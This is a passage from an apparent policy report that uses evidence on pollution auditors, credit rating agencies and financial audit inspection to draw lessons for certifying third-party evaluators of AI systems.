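J-PAL describes the new scheme as a success of evidence-based policy but gives no measurements of audit accuracy since then. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warned that the effects might weaken, for example if the engineers who did the back-checks began to collude with the auditors.

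India's national government later adopted random assignment too. The Environment Audit Rules, issued by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025), require auditors to renew their registration every five years. An agency monitors their performance, and the government can bar them for misconduct. The rules leave fees to later guidelines, so they don't themselves guarantee payment from a central fund. One rule requires auditors to be assigned to projects at random, but two others mention audits assigned by a project's owner. If owners can choose some of their auditors, those auditors will again have a reason to please them.

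AI evaluation would be harder to reform in this way than pollution auditing. An engineer can return to the same chimney ten days later and measure the same pollutant with the same equipment. AI evaluators can rarely repeat each other's work that exactly, which would make it harder to tell an inaccurate report from one that reasonably differs. Evaluators are also less interchangeable than pollution auditors, so random assignment could send a biology specialist to test for hacking.

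A certifier could respond by assigning evaluators at random within each speciality, but in such a small field some specialities might contain only two or three organisations. The assignments could also last longer than a year. Duflo and colleagues suggest this for complex work in which an auditor needs time to learn about a client, provided the client still has no say in choosing the next auditor.

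## Credit rating agencies: what reputation and registration achieved

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay. They have depended on their reputations for decades and, more recently, have also been subject to formal registration. Three firms dominate the industry: Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. A bond's issuer usually pays for the rating, and investors read it free. Ratings run from AAA, the safest, down through AA, A and BBB to the speculative grades. Each step, such as from AA to AA−, is called a notch. Many pension funds and money market funds can hold only "investment-grade" bonds, which are rated BBB− or better, so an issuer with a poor rating has fewer potential buyers and pays more interest. In the US, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) registers agencies, examines them every year and can suspend them.

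AI developers and bond issuers both choose and pay the firms that assess them. Outsiders rely on these assessments and can't easily check them, and only a few firms have the expertise to make them. But the accuracy of credit ratings is much easier to measure, because an agency rates thousands of bonds on a single scale, its competitors often rate the same bonds, and some borrowers default every year.

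### When S&P began charging issuers

Rating agencies once charged investors for ratings. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P in July 1974, so for four years the two agencies rated the same bonds under different payment systems. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared their ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P started charging them too, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average and the difference disappeared. Safer bonds can't explain the rise, because Moody's was rating the same bonds.

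S&P raised its ratings only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. The higher ratings saved an average issuer about 0.1 percentage points of interest, or $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P did not necessarily become less accurate, since its earlier ratings may have been too strict.

The distortion in S&P's ratings, a fifth of a category, was small compared with the false reports of Gujarat's pollution auditors, who were also paid by the companies they judged. But investors traded on S&P's ratings and saw which borrowers defaulted, while Gujarat's regulator hardly used the auditors' reports.

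An issuer's influence over its rating agency may grow over time. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that firms with a longer relationship with an agency had better ratings than similar firms but defaulted just as often. Investors apparently noticed, because they paid less for those firms' bonds.

### The case that reputation worked for ordinary bonds

For ordinary corporate bonds, ratings have been fairly informative despite the conflict of interest. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) studied US corporate ratings from 1995 to 2006. In industries where S&P and Moody's faced little competition, firms that S&P rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it rated investment-grade.

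Issuer-paid agencies can also be more accurate than one that investors pay. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared the three large agencies with Egan-Jones, a small agency that sold its ratings to investors. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and its accuracy was similar or worse. Prices responded more strongly when an issuer-paid agency changed a rating than when Egan-Jones did.

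The honesty condition for an evaluator that depends on its clients suggests why reputation could keep credit rating agencies honest. A large agency has thousands of corporate clients, so it loses very little revenue if one leaves over an honest rating, and a rating that is much too generous may soon embarrass it.

Public criticism may have made agencies more careful too. The energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom collapsed in 2001 and 2002, and critics blamed the agencies for warning investors too late. Later research found that corporate ratings became stricter from 2002, and that agencies became more accurate and downgraded troubled companies sooner. New regulation arrived at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from concern for reputation.

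### A third agency arrives

Fitch was a minor competitor until the late 1990s. In the median industry, it issued less than a tenth of corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare industries.

Where Fitch had a larger market share, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, and those ratings were less closely related to the interest investors demanded and predicted default less well. Firms with speculative ratings were 2.2 times as likely to default as investment-grade firms, compared with 7.7 times where Fitch's share was smaller. Becker and Milbourn suggest that competition reduced the future profits S&P and Moody's could expect from a good reputation, so they had less reason to protect it. Company accounts predicted default as well in the industries where Fitch expanded as they did elsewhere, which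 suggests that default was not harder to predict in those industries.

These two figures show how much easier it is to score a rating agency than an AI evaluator. Suppose an agency rates equal numbers of investment-grade and speculative firms. If its ratings are as good as S&P's were when it faced little competition, about 89% of the firms that default will have had speculative ratings. If they are as poor as S&P's were when it faced a lot, about 69% will. Each default provides on average 0.11 nats of evidence that the agency is the better kind. An observer who starts at even odds therefore needs about 42 defaults to reach odds of 99 to 1. Defaults cluster, which makes each one somewhat less informative, but a single bad year can produce more than 42 among the world's rated companies. The 290 or so AI evaluations needed in the running example would take many years.

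Other economists dispute that competition harms ratings. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, allowed for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the ratings that companies received. Competition may also help when it ends a monopoly. Baghai and Becker (2016), in *Reputation and Competition in the Credit Ratings Market*, cite research showing that ratings of insurance companies improved when a newcomer challenged the only established agency. They suggest that the effect of competition may depend on who uses the ratings, or on whether the market starts with one agency or two.

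### A competitor paid by investors

Egan-Jones seems to have had a better effect on S&P than Fitch did. In *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?*, Xia (2014) compared S&P's ratings of each firm before and after Egan-Jones began to cover it. According to the CFA Institute's 2014 digest, the study covered 588 firms between 1999 and 2011 and found that S&P's ratings became three times more responsive to changes in credit risk. Share and bond traders had a clear motive to notice, and they reacted more strongly to S&P's downgrades than before.

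S&P changed its behaviour only when Egan-Jones had rated a firm lower than S&P had. If S&P had been copying useful information, it should have responded to higher ratings too. Xia concludes that S&P was protecting its reputation, because a competitor's lower rating would make S&P look lenient if the firm later defaulted.

The competitor could have this effect without being more accurate than S&P, as long as it rated the same firms, published its ratings and had no reason to please those firms. Insurers or governments could fund an AI evaluator to do the same. But the evaluator would need access to the models, whereas a rating agency can learn a lot about a company from its public accounts.

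Chinese issuers have paid for most ratings, and several companies with top ratings have defaulted. Caixin Global's *China's Scandal-Hit Credit Ratings Industry Seeks a New Beginning* (2025) reports that some agencies are now testing a system in which investors pay for full reports while short summaries stay free. The free summaries may weaken the plan, because investors who can already see the rating have less reason to buy the full report.

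### The failure of 2008

Reputation failed badly in structured finance, where banks turn pools of loans into new securities. In a collateralised debt obligation (CDO), a bank collects loans or bonds and divides the income from them into layers called tranches. Losses hit the lowest tranche first and the top one last, so even a pool of risky loans can support some AAA securities. The rating agency has to decide how large the AAA tranche can safely be.

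From June 2007, the agencies had to reverse many of these judgements. *The Credit Rating Crisis* reports more than 2,000 downgrades of structured products in November 2007 alone, and 500 tranches fell by more than ten notches. Over 11,000 of the downgrades in the crisis affected securities that had been rated AAA.

Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared a top agency's ratings of 916 CDOs with the results of the agency's own model. Their 2009 draft reports that the agency departed from the model in the issuer's favour 84% of the time. On average, the adjustment added 12.1% of the deal to the AAA tranche. It was largest in the fifth of CDOs with the smallest AAA tranches under the model, where the agency raised the average from 42.6% of the deal to 69.4%, and almost zero in the fifth with the largest.

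Neither the experience of a CDO's managers nor features such as insurance, which might have justified overruling the model, explained these adjustments, and CDOs with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely. Before April 2007, 91% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's default standard for AA. After accounting for both the adjustments and the use of the looser default standard, Griffin and Tang found that the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating, eight notches lower.

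*Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) compared one agency's ratings department, which dealt with new business, with its surveillance department, which monitored existing CDOs and had different financial incentives. The ratings department made more favourable assumptions, and where it did, later downgrades were more likely. The agency may still have made honest mistakes, as few people foresaw the fall in American house prices, but the comparison makes this less convincing as a full explanation. The agency had people who could judge the risk better, so replacing the staff would not have removed the problem, as with Gujarat's audit firms.

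Competition between agencies seems to have made them more lenient. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* finds that agencies departed further from their own models, in the issuer's favour, when a competitor had made more generous assumptions. AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one, although investors had paid extra for the second rating. If issuers had just chosen the most favourable of several honest ratings, tranches that satisfied two agencies should have been safer than those rated by one.

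The Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, defends the agencies in *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020). The report points out that even among mortgage securities and CDOs, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years, and it concludes that issuer payment gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. But an agency can rank securities correctly and still rate nearly all of them too highly. Investors who were allowed to hold only AAA securities needed to know whether the top tranche was safe, not just whether it was safer than the one below.

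In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy researcher Keller Scholl applies this history to proposals for licensed AI evaluators. Scholl argues that the rating agencies followed their incentives, since a strict agency would have lost market share immediately, while a lenient one would face punishment perhaps a decade later, and never enough to threaten its survival. Scholl expects licensed evaluators to compete in the same way on speed and cost.

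| | Ordinary corporate bonds | Structured products before 2008 | Advanced AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | Thousands of companies | Banks that each arranged many deals | A handful of developers |
| When failures appear | Some every year | Many at once, after years of growth | Rarely, and often out of public view |
| Other evidence for outsiders | Company accounts, market prices | Little reliable information before the sale | Few tests they can repeat |

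AI evaluation resembles structured finance more than ordinary bonds. Assigning evaluators at random, as the Gujarat trial did with auditors, might help, but Scholl objects that it would remove the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. An AI certifier could keep some of that competition by giving more assignments to evaluators that find more planted defects, much as the trial paid accurate auditors more.

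### What S&P did after it lost its good name

A damaged reputation might make a rating agency more careful, because it has to win back investors' trust. A mistake by S&P in 2011 provides an unusually clean test of this. *Reputations and credit ratings* (Baghai and Becker, 2020) follows S&P's behaviour in the market for commercial mortgage-backed securities, which banks create from loans on offices, shops, hotels and similar property. The paper concentrates on "fusion" deals, which combine a few large loans with many smaller ones.

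In December 2010, S&P changed how it calculated whether a property's income would cover its loan payments. Its ratings used the new method, but its reports to investors still showed figures from the old one. Investors began asking questions in July 2011, and S&P found the inconsistency. On July 28 it withdrew its preliminary ratings from a $1.5 billion deal that Goldman Sachs was about to complete. The withdrawal delayed the deal for weeks and infuriated both issuers and investors.

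S&P then got no work on fusion deals for more than a year. It continued to rate other kinds of commercial mortgage securities, and Moody's and Fitch continued to rate fusion deals. In September 2012, S&P published new criteria that gave its analysts more discretion, and some investors called the criteria lenient. A few weeks later, S&P returned to the fusion market with a deal from JP Morgan. The bank hired three other agencies for the same deal, which some investors saw as an attempt to calm worries about S&P.

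Most of these securities had ratings from at least two agencies, so Baghai and Becker could compare S&P's rating of each tranche with those of Moody's and Fitch. Their 2016 draft covers 153 fusion deals between 2008 and 2014. S&P never disagreed with the other two about a tranche before July 2011, but its ratings were more generous than theirs afterwards.

| Group of securities | How much more generous S&P became |
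|---|---|
| All fusion tranches | 0.09 notches |
| Leaving out tranches that every agency rated AAA | 0.23 notches |
| Deals from issuers with a large market share | 0.14 notches |
| Deals from issuers with a small market share | 0.03 notches (could be chance) |
| Other commercial mortgage securities | No clear change |

S&P became clearly more generous only with the issuers that could offer it the most work, and only in the part of the market where it had lost its business. It regained some of that business after September 2012. Relative to its two competitors, its share of deals fell by about 70 percentage points while it was shut out, and was still about 43 points below its original level afterward.

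The effect is small, and Baghai and Becker are cautious about its cause. S&P may have won work by cutting its fees. Its new method might also have been better, and Moody's and Fitch too strict. Defaults could not settle the question, because none of the later deals had defaulted when the draft appeared. But a better method would not obviously favour the largest issuers.

S&P's experience is evidence against the idea that a damaged reputation makes a rating agency careful again. An agency that loses investors' trust has less credibility to sell to issuers, but it can still offer them generous ratings. Because issuers choose which agency to hire, generosity may win back business faster than rebuilding trust would.

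Losing clients also makes each remaining client more important. The evaluator in the earlier example needed twelve equal clients because honesty was more profitable than leniency only if no client supplied more than 9% of its profit. If a scandal drives away six of the twelve, each remaining client supplies 16.7%, and leniency becomes more profitable.

This seems to contradict the improvement in corporate ratings after Enron. One difference is that the public blamed all the large agencies for Enron, so issuers had no untarnished agency to turn to and no single agency needed to win back lost market share. In 2011, only S&P was in trouble. S&P also had many corporate clients, whereas a few banks could give it most of the fusion deals it wanted.

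S&P stopped a deal after finding a problem in its own work, and then lost the business. AI evaluators could also lose clients if they admitted a mistake just before a launch. A certifier that wanted them to admit mistakes would have to protect them from that loss. It should also check an evaluator's work more closely after a scandal, rather than assume that the scandal has made the evaluator more careful.

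### Registration, examinations and suspensions

For decades, SEC staff decided informally which agencies' ratings counted for regulatory purposes. They asked mainly whether the market already regarded an agency as reliable, so official recognition depended on reputation. The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 replaced this process with formal registration, partly to encourage competition. In its rules for the new system, the SEC acknowledged that critics had called the old process opaque.

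The 2006 law came too late to influence most of the ratings that failed in 2008. It also forbade the SEC to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US response to the financial crisis, added annual examinations and an Office of Credit Ratings. Examiners can check whether an agency follows its own methods, but they can't tell it to use better ones.

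In 2013, even this limited check found that one large agency and five smaller ones had not followed their own methods, according to Carrier Management (2013), an insurance trade publication. Four smaller agencies had failed to separate their analysts from their sales staff, and all the large ones had kept inadequate records. Five years later, ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Credit Ratings Exam Report Details Compliance Snafus* (2018) reported improvements in procedures, but some agencies were still not following their own criteria.

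The SEC didn't name the agencies at fault in its 2013 report or its two earlier ones, so investors couldn't use the findings to decide which agency to trust. Anonymity may make agencies more willing to cooperate with examiners, but it also prevents inspection findings from affecting an individual agency's reputation in the market.

The SEC has stronger powers. Under the U.S. Code, it can censure a registered agency, limit its activities, suspend it for up to twelve months or revoke its registration. Dodd-Frank also allows it to suspend or revoke an agency's registration for one class of securities if the agency's ratings in that class are inaccurate. An agency could lose the right to rate mortgage securities but still rate companies. An AI certifier would have the same option if it certified evaluators by speciality. It could suspend or revoke an evaluator's certification for dangerous biology,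 where its testing was poor, without affecting its certification for hacking, where its testing was good.

The SEC's two best-known sanctions against rating agencies were for misleading statements. In January 2013, Egan-Jones agreed to stop rating asset-backed and government securities as a registered agency for at least 18 months, because it had exaggerated its experience with them when it applied to register. In January 2015, the SEC barred S&P from rating fusion deals for a year. It accused S&P of misleading investors about its calculations in 2011 and its new criteria in 2012, and S&P paid about $58 million to settle the charges.

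The SEC appears never to have revoked an agency's registration for inaccurate ratings. Its specific power to do so dates only from 2010, and inaccuracy is hard to prove because a rating is a statement of probability. A default by one AAA borrower proves very little, and the agency can blame a string of defaults on a bad year. A false statement in a registration application is much easier to prove. Revoking the registration of one of the three agencies that investors, banks and regulators all relied on would also have been extremely disruptive, so the threat was least credible against the firms whose mistakes could do the most damage.

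S&P lost little business because of its suspension. GlobalCapital's *The SEC banned who from rating what?* predicted that issuers and investors would hardly notice, because S&P's market share had already fallen to a tenth of its 2007 level. The suspension also came more than two years after S&P had used lenient criteria to win back work. It removed a competitor for a year but did not change how issuers chose among the agencies. When S&P returned in early 2016, investors feared an "arms race" between agencies to offer easier terms, according to GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies approach a crossroad in CMBS*.

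### Heavier penalties and needless warnings

Dodd-Frank also made it easier for investors to sue agencies and for the SEC to bring claims against them. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Tang and Palia, 2014) used corporate bond ratings from 2006 to 2012 to test whether this made them more accurate. It found that agencies became stricter and their ratings less informative.

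After the law passed, the odds that a bond received a speculative rating were 1.19 times as high as before for otherwise similar bonds, and the odds of a "false warning" were 1.84 times as high. Investors seem to have taken downgrades less seriously. Before the law, a downgrade lowered the price of a company's bonds by an average of 1.02% and its shares by 2.46%. Afterwards, the falls were 0.65% and 1.25%. Reactions to bond upgrades did not change.

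Dimitrov and colleagues count a speculative rating as a false warning if the bond doesn't default within a year. Most speculative bonds survive that long, so many of these ratings were reasonable, and the increase in false warnings is more informative than the label "false". The results remained similar after the researchers allowed for economic conditions, which they needed to check because the financial crisis could have made agencies stricter without any new law. The results also became stronger as the law's passage became more certain.

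Agencies had good reason to be too strict, because investors may sue when an investment-grade bond defaults but rarely sue when a speculative one pays in full. The change was largest in industries where Fitch had a small market share and S&P and Moody's probably had the most valuable reputations to protect. In those industries, the odds of a false warning rose to more than eight times their earlier level.

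Such penalties could give AI evaluators another reason to exaggerate, which would make it more important for a certifier to plant sound systems as well as defective ones. However, the study covers only corporate bonds, whose ratings were already fairly good. Somewhat stricter ratings might have helped in structured finance.

Another part of Dodd-Frank made agencies liable as experts for ratings that appeared in the official documents for a new security. The agencies refused to let issuers include their ratings, so the market for new asset-backed securities, which needed them, froze. The SEC then suspended the rule for structured products. The agencies defeated the rule because they all refused at once and issuers had no other registered firms to turn to. A small group of certified AI evaluators would have similar power if developers needed their approval to release a model.

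## Financial auditors and medical device certifiers under inspection

Regulators of financial auditors go further than the SEC did with rating agencies. They read the auditors' files, and in the US they publish their findings on each named firm. A financial auditor examines a company's accounts and publishes an opinion on whether they are reliable. The company pays for the audit, investors rely on it, and a bad audit may do no visible harm for years. Makers of medical devices in the European Union likewise hire and pay the private organisations that certify their products. After a scandal, the EU made all of these organisations reapply for their licences.

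### Whether clients and investors punish a bad auditor

If investors care who audited a company, bad news about an auditor should lower its clients' share prices. The best-known test concerns Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. On January 10, 2002, Andersen admitted that its staff had destroyed documents from the Enron audit. Chaney and Philipich (2002), in *Shredded Reputation*, found that shares in Andersen's other clients fell over the next three days. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt study ties public perception of auditor reputation to companies’ market value* (2002) puts the fall at 2% for 284 large and medium-sized clients, and at 4% for clients of the Houston office, which had audited Enron. The average client lost $37.1 million, for a total of more than $10 billion.

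Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008), in *The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal*, attribute the fall in the share prices of Andersen's clients to two other factors. Oil prices dropped sharply in the same few days, and Andersen's clients were in different industries from those of the other big audit firms. Together, these factors explain why Andersen's clients did worse than other companies, and why its Houston clients did worst. The researchers also found little evidence on two other dates in the Enron affair that investors were reacting to Andersen's reputation.

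Andersen eventually lost its clients, but the timing makes it hard to say why. *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation* (Skinner and Srinivasan, 2012) cites research showing that 95% of the post-scandal switches away from Andersen came after the US government indicted the firm in March 2002. By then clients had to leave regardless of what they thought of its audits, because the firm might not survive. American investors can also sue auditors, so they may value a big audit firm for its ability to pay damages rather than for careful audits.

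Germany provides a cleaner test because its law limits auditors' liability to shareholders. KPMG was in the news for months after the accounts of its client ComROAD, a technology company, turned out to be false. Weber, Willenborg and Zhang (2008), in *Does Auditor Reputation Matter?*, found that the shares of KPMG's other clients fell by 3% around the main events, and by more at companies that probably had a greater need for a good audit. More clients than usual also left KPMG that year. Most were small and had recently gone public, as ComROAD had, so KPMG may have dropped some of them to reduce its risk.

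In Japan, investors rarely sued auditors. ChuoAoyama, the local affiliate of PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), was one of the country's four largest audit firms. Its client Kanebo, a cosmetics company, had overstated its income by about 200 billion yen ($1.9 billion). Prosecutors searched ChuoAoyama's offices in July 2005 and later charged three of its auditors, who pleaded guilty in March 2006. In May the Japanese regulator ordered the firm to stop auditing for two months, although the financial community had expected a modest fine.

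Skinner and Srinivasan counted 471 listed clients at ChuoAoyama in the year to March 2005 and 469 in the year to March 2006, so the search and the charges drove almost no clients away. The number fell to 362 the following year, even including clients that moved to a new firm PwC had set up. ChuoAoyama lost 23.7% of its clients, compared with about 1% in most years at the other large firms. Larger and faster-growing companies were more likely to leave, perhaps because their investors cared more about the audit.

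| Auditor | Change in other clients' share prices | Clients that left |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur Andersen, US | Down 2% in three days, but oil prices may explain it | Nearly all after the indictment |
| KPMG, Germany | Down 3% around the main events | More than usual, mostly small |
| ChuoAoyama, Japan | Down about 0.15% on the days around the main events | 23.7% in a year |

The departures from ChuoAoyama are the best evidence here that clients punish a bad auditor, but the regulator helped cause them. Japanese companies must have an auditor at all times, so the suspension forced clients to look for a temporary one. That search made leaving for good much easier. Of 453 clients whose choices are known, 199 hired a temporary auditor and came back, 99 went without an auditor for two months and came back, and 155 appointed a new one.

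Even this punishment was milder than the total loss of business assumed in the theory. The evaluator in the earlier example had a 10% chance of being exposed and losing its whole business, and it needed 12 equal clients for honesty to be the more profitable choice. If it lost only 23.7% of its business when exposed, it would need 47.

A second scandal led the firm to close. Irregularities emerged at another client, Nikko Cordial, in December 2006, and PwC announced the closure two months later. The firm's staff and clients then moved to other auditors, often together. In Japan the partners responsible for an audit sign the report by name. None of the clients that left PwC's network after the suspension kept the same signatory, but between 27% and 54% of those that moved because of the closure did, depending on their new auditor. Closing a firm can therefore leave many of its people doing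 the same job for the same clients, so an AI certifier that removed an evaluator would need to find out where the evaluator's staff had gone.

### Why it is hard to threaten a large firm

The Japanese regulator had to soften its suspension of the audit firm ChuoAoyama. It started the suspension on July 1, just after most companies had finished their annual reports, and admitted it was not sure every client could find a temporary auditor. It then seems to have tolerated the 99 companies that went without one. ChuoAoyama audited about a fifth of the country's listed companies, and only three other firms were of similar size.

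The US is in a similar position. According to Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Aandeel big four op Amerikaanse controlemarkt stabiel* (2026), Deloitte audits 926 SEC-registered companies, EY 799, PwC 744 and KPMG 639. Together, these "Big Four" firms have 51% of the market by number of companies and about 80% by value. If EY lost its licence and all its clients wanted to move to the other three, those firms would have to take on 35% more clients. Some of EY's clients couldn't choose freely among them, because an auditor has to be independent and a firm may already be selling the client other services.

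A certifier that removed a Big Four firm would harm hundreds of companies that had done nothing wrong, and the firms know this. As in the models of renewal over a long career, the threat of dismissal is least credible when a replacement is hardest to find, and each removal makes the next harder to carry out. Andersen's collapse already reduced the number of such firms from five to four.

A large audit firm's size may not keep its audits honest, because the partner who does each audit may have only a handful of clients. A firm with 900 clients loses almost nothing when one leaves, so by the earlier arithmetic even a tiny chance of exposure should keep the firm honest. But if a partner's pay and promotion depend on keeping five equal clients, the chance of exposure must be about 22% before honesty is in the partner's interest. This may be why Andersen's huge client list did so little to keep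 its Houston audits honest. Large consulting firms that evaluate AI systems could have the same weakness if one team's income depended on one developer.

### Opening the auditors' files

After Enron collapsed, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). An audit firm must register with the board before it can audit a listed company. Registration does not expire, so there is no renewal decision like the one in the models. The board inspects each firm every year if it audits more than 100 public companies, and at least every three years otherwise.

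Inspectors choose some of the firm's audits, mostly the riskier ones and a few at random, and read the working papers. The most serious kind of finding is that the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it, though the accounts may still have been correct. The board therefore observes effort fairly directly, which the certifier in the models can't do, and it doesn't have to wait for a company to fail.

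The firm sees a draft report and has 30 days to object before the board publishes it. The board withholds criticisms of the firm's internal quality controls for a year and releases them only if the firm has not fixed the problems by then. In September, PCAOB (2026) released such criticisms from two earlier reports. The rule gives a firm a reason to improve after a bad inspection, and so resembles the forgiveness that works better than certain dismissal in the theory.

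Inspection can also distinguish good firms from weak ones quickly. Suppose a good firm has serious deficiencies in 8% of its inspected audits and a weak firm in 34%, which are roughly the 2025 rates of the Big Four and of BDO, discussed below. Each inspected audit of a good firm then provides 0.19 nats of evidence on average. An observer who started at even odds would need about 24 audits to reach odds of 99 to 1, and the board inspects 64 a year at each of the Big Four. In the running example, a certifier that relied on accidents needed about 290 evaluations. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of inspection, because firms with riskier clients will have more deficiencies for the same effort, but the gain in speed is still very large.

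### Who left

Inspection might improve audits by driving out bad auditors or by making the others work harder. On the first, DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, found that more than 600 small auditors stopped auditing listed companies after the 2002 law. Those that left were worse than those that stayed. They were more likely to have avoided peer review or broken the board's rules, and they received harsher reports when peer reviewers or inspectors examined their work.

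Their clients also got stricter auditors, who were more likely to issue a "going concern" opinion, a warning that the company may not survive the coming year. Clients dislike these warnings, so an auditor that issues one is probably not trying to please them.

These 600 firms left on their own. Inspection is harder on a careless auditor than a careful one, because the careless one must either change how it works or expect a bad report. An auditor with only one or two listed clients may easily decide that keeping them isn't worth the trouble. A certifier can therefore screen out some careless firms just by announcing that it will inspect them.

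Fargher, Jiang and Yu challenge this result in *Further Evidence on the Effect of Regulation*. They measured quality from clients' accounts, using how much profits depended on unusual accounting adjustments and how often clients later had to correct the accounts. On these measures, the small auditors that left were no worse than the small ones that replaced them.

The disagreement is mostly about what counts as a good auditor. DeFond and Lennox measured whether a firm followed procedures and how reviewers judged it. A firm that already planned to leave had little reason to work on either, which would make the leavers look worse than they had been. Fargher and colleagues could have missed a real difference, because corrected accounts are rare and unusual adjustments often have innocent causes. The greater number of going-concern warnings is harder to dismiss, though a new auditor may just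 be more cautious about a client it doesn't know. Inspection probably drove out some poor auditors, as well as some that were small but not poor.

### How those who stayed changed

The evidence on discipline is stronger because some governments blocked inspections, which created a comparison group. The board must inspect every auditor of a company listed in the US, including foreign auditors, but these governments would not let its inspectors in. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared foreign auditors that the board could inspect with those it couldn't. The auditors open to inspection gave more going-concern opinions and reported more serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients manipulated profits less. The two groups had been indistinguishable before inspections began.

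This makes it unlikely that the countries that admitted inspectors simply had better auditors. The benefit also appeared in countries that already had their own audit regulator.

Inspection seems to improve even the audits that inspectors cannot see. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied foreign auditors' work for clients not listed in the US, across 55 countries. These audits improved after an auditor's first inspection, and by more than they had under the threat of inspection alone. An auditor that took care only over work inspectors can see, like an evaluator that works hard only when it recognises a planted defect, would have had no need to improve them. Inspection probably changed the training, checklists or habits that a firm uses for all its clients.

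Inspection also affects the market. Aobdia and Shroff (2017) found that foreign auditors gained 4% to 6% of market share from local competitors after the board published reports on them, though the gain was much smaller if the report listed many deficiencies. Clients could see which firms had done well, whereas the SEC left out the names of the rating agencies it criticised. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, by Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, found that investors responded more strongly to companies' news about profits once the auditors were under public oversight, which suggests that they trusted the figures more.

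An auditor can defeat inspection if it knows which audits the inspectors will examine. Former employees of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board who had joined KPMG's American firm, and a board employee who hoped to join it, gave the firm confidential lists of audits due for inspection. KPMG staff then went back over those files. The firm dismissed several partners in April 2017, prosecutors brought charges in January 2018, and KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Planted cases and surprise checks also depend on secrecy, and secrets can easily leak when people move between inspecting firms and working for them. AI evaluation is exposed to the same risk because it has even fewer people to draw inspectors from.

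### The board's record up to 2026

The board's inspection results have varied considerably. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 12% of the Big Four audits they examined in 2020, 16% in 2021 and 26% in both 2022 and 2023, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives later figures for the six largest firms.

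| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

In 2023 inspectors found that BDO had too little evidence for its opinion in 25 of the 29 audits they examined. BDO kept its registration, and two years later the share of its inspected audits with this problem had fallen by more than half. A strict cut-off rule would have ended its registration. Publicity and repeated inspection seem to have worked better in this case than removal would have, if the figures are comparable across years.

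PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) reports that the deficiency rate across all inspected firms fell from 46% in 2023 to 39% in 2024. A staff report in October 2026 found that a wide range of firms continued to improve in 2025, according to Bramwell's *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (2026). Auditors of brokerage firms remain much worse. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they reviewed in 2025, down from more than 75%, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

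The fall at the Big Four from 20% to 8% in one year has raised suspicion. George Kramer, a lawyer who worked for the board for twelve years, explains why in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). Chance can't explain the fall, since random variation would produce one that large about once in 14,000 times. If the earlier improvement had continued at the same pace, the rate would have been 14% to 17%.

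EY attributes its result to spending $1 billion on technology and staff, but the board had also changed. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC, which oversees the board, then replaced all but one of its members, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff. In July 2026 a large law firm told audit firms that there had never been a better time to challenge inspection findings. The four reports are dated up to nine weeks apart, although all four had the same date a year earlier, and Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings after the firms objected. EY's report came last, and the board's chairman and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work at EY.

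Kramer admits that this is speculation about a confidential process. The inspectors still found deficiencies in a third of the audits they examined at BDO and Grant Thornton, so they had not stopped looking. But Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that regulators in 52 jurisdictions together found slightly more problems in 2025 than in 2024, so the American improvement was not part of a worldwide one. It seems most plausible that American audits did improve somewhat and that inspections also became somewhat more lenient.

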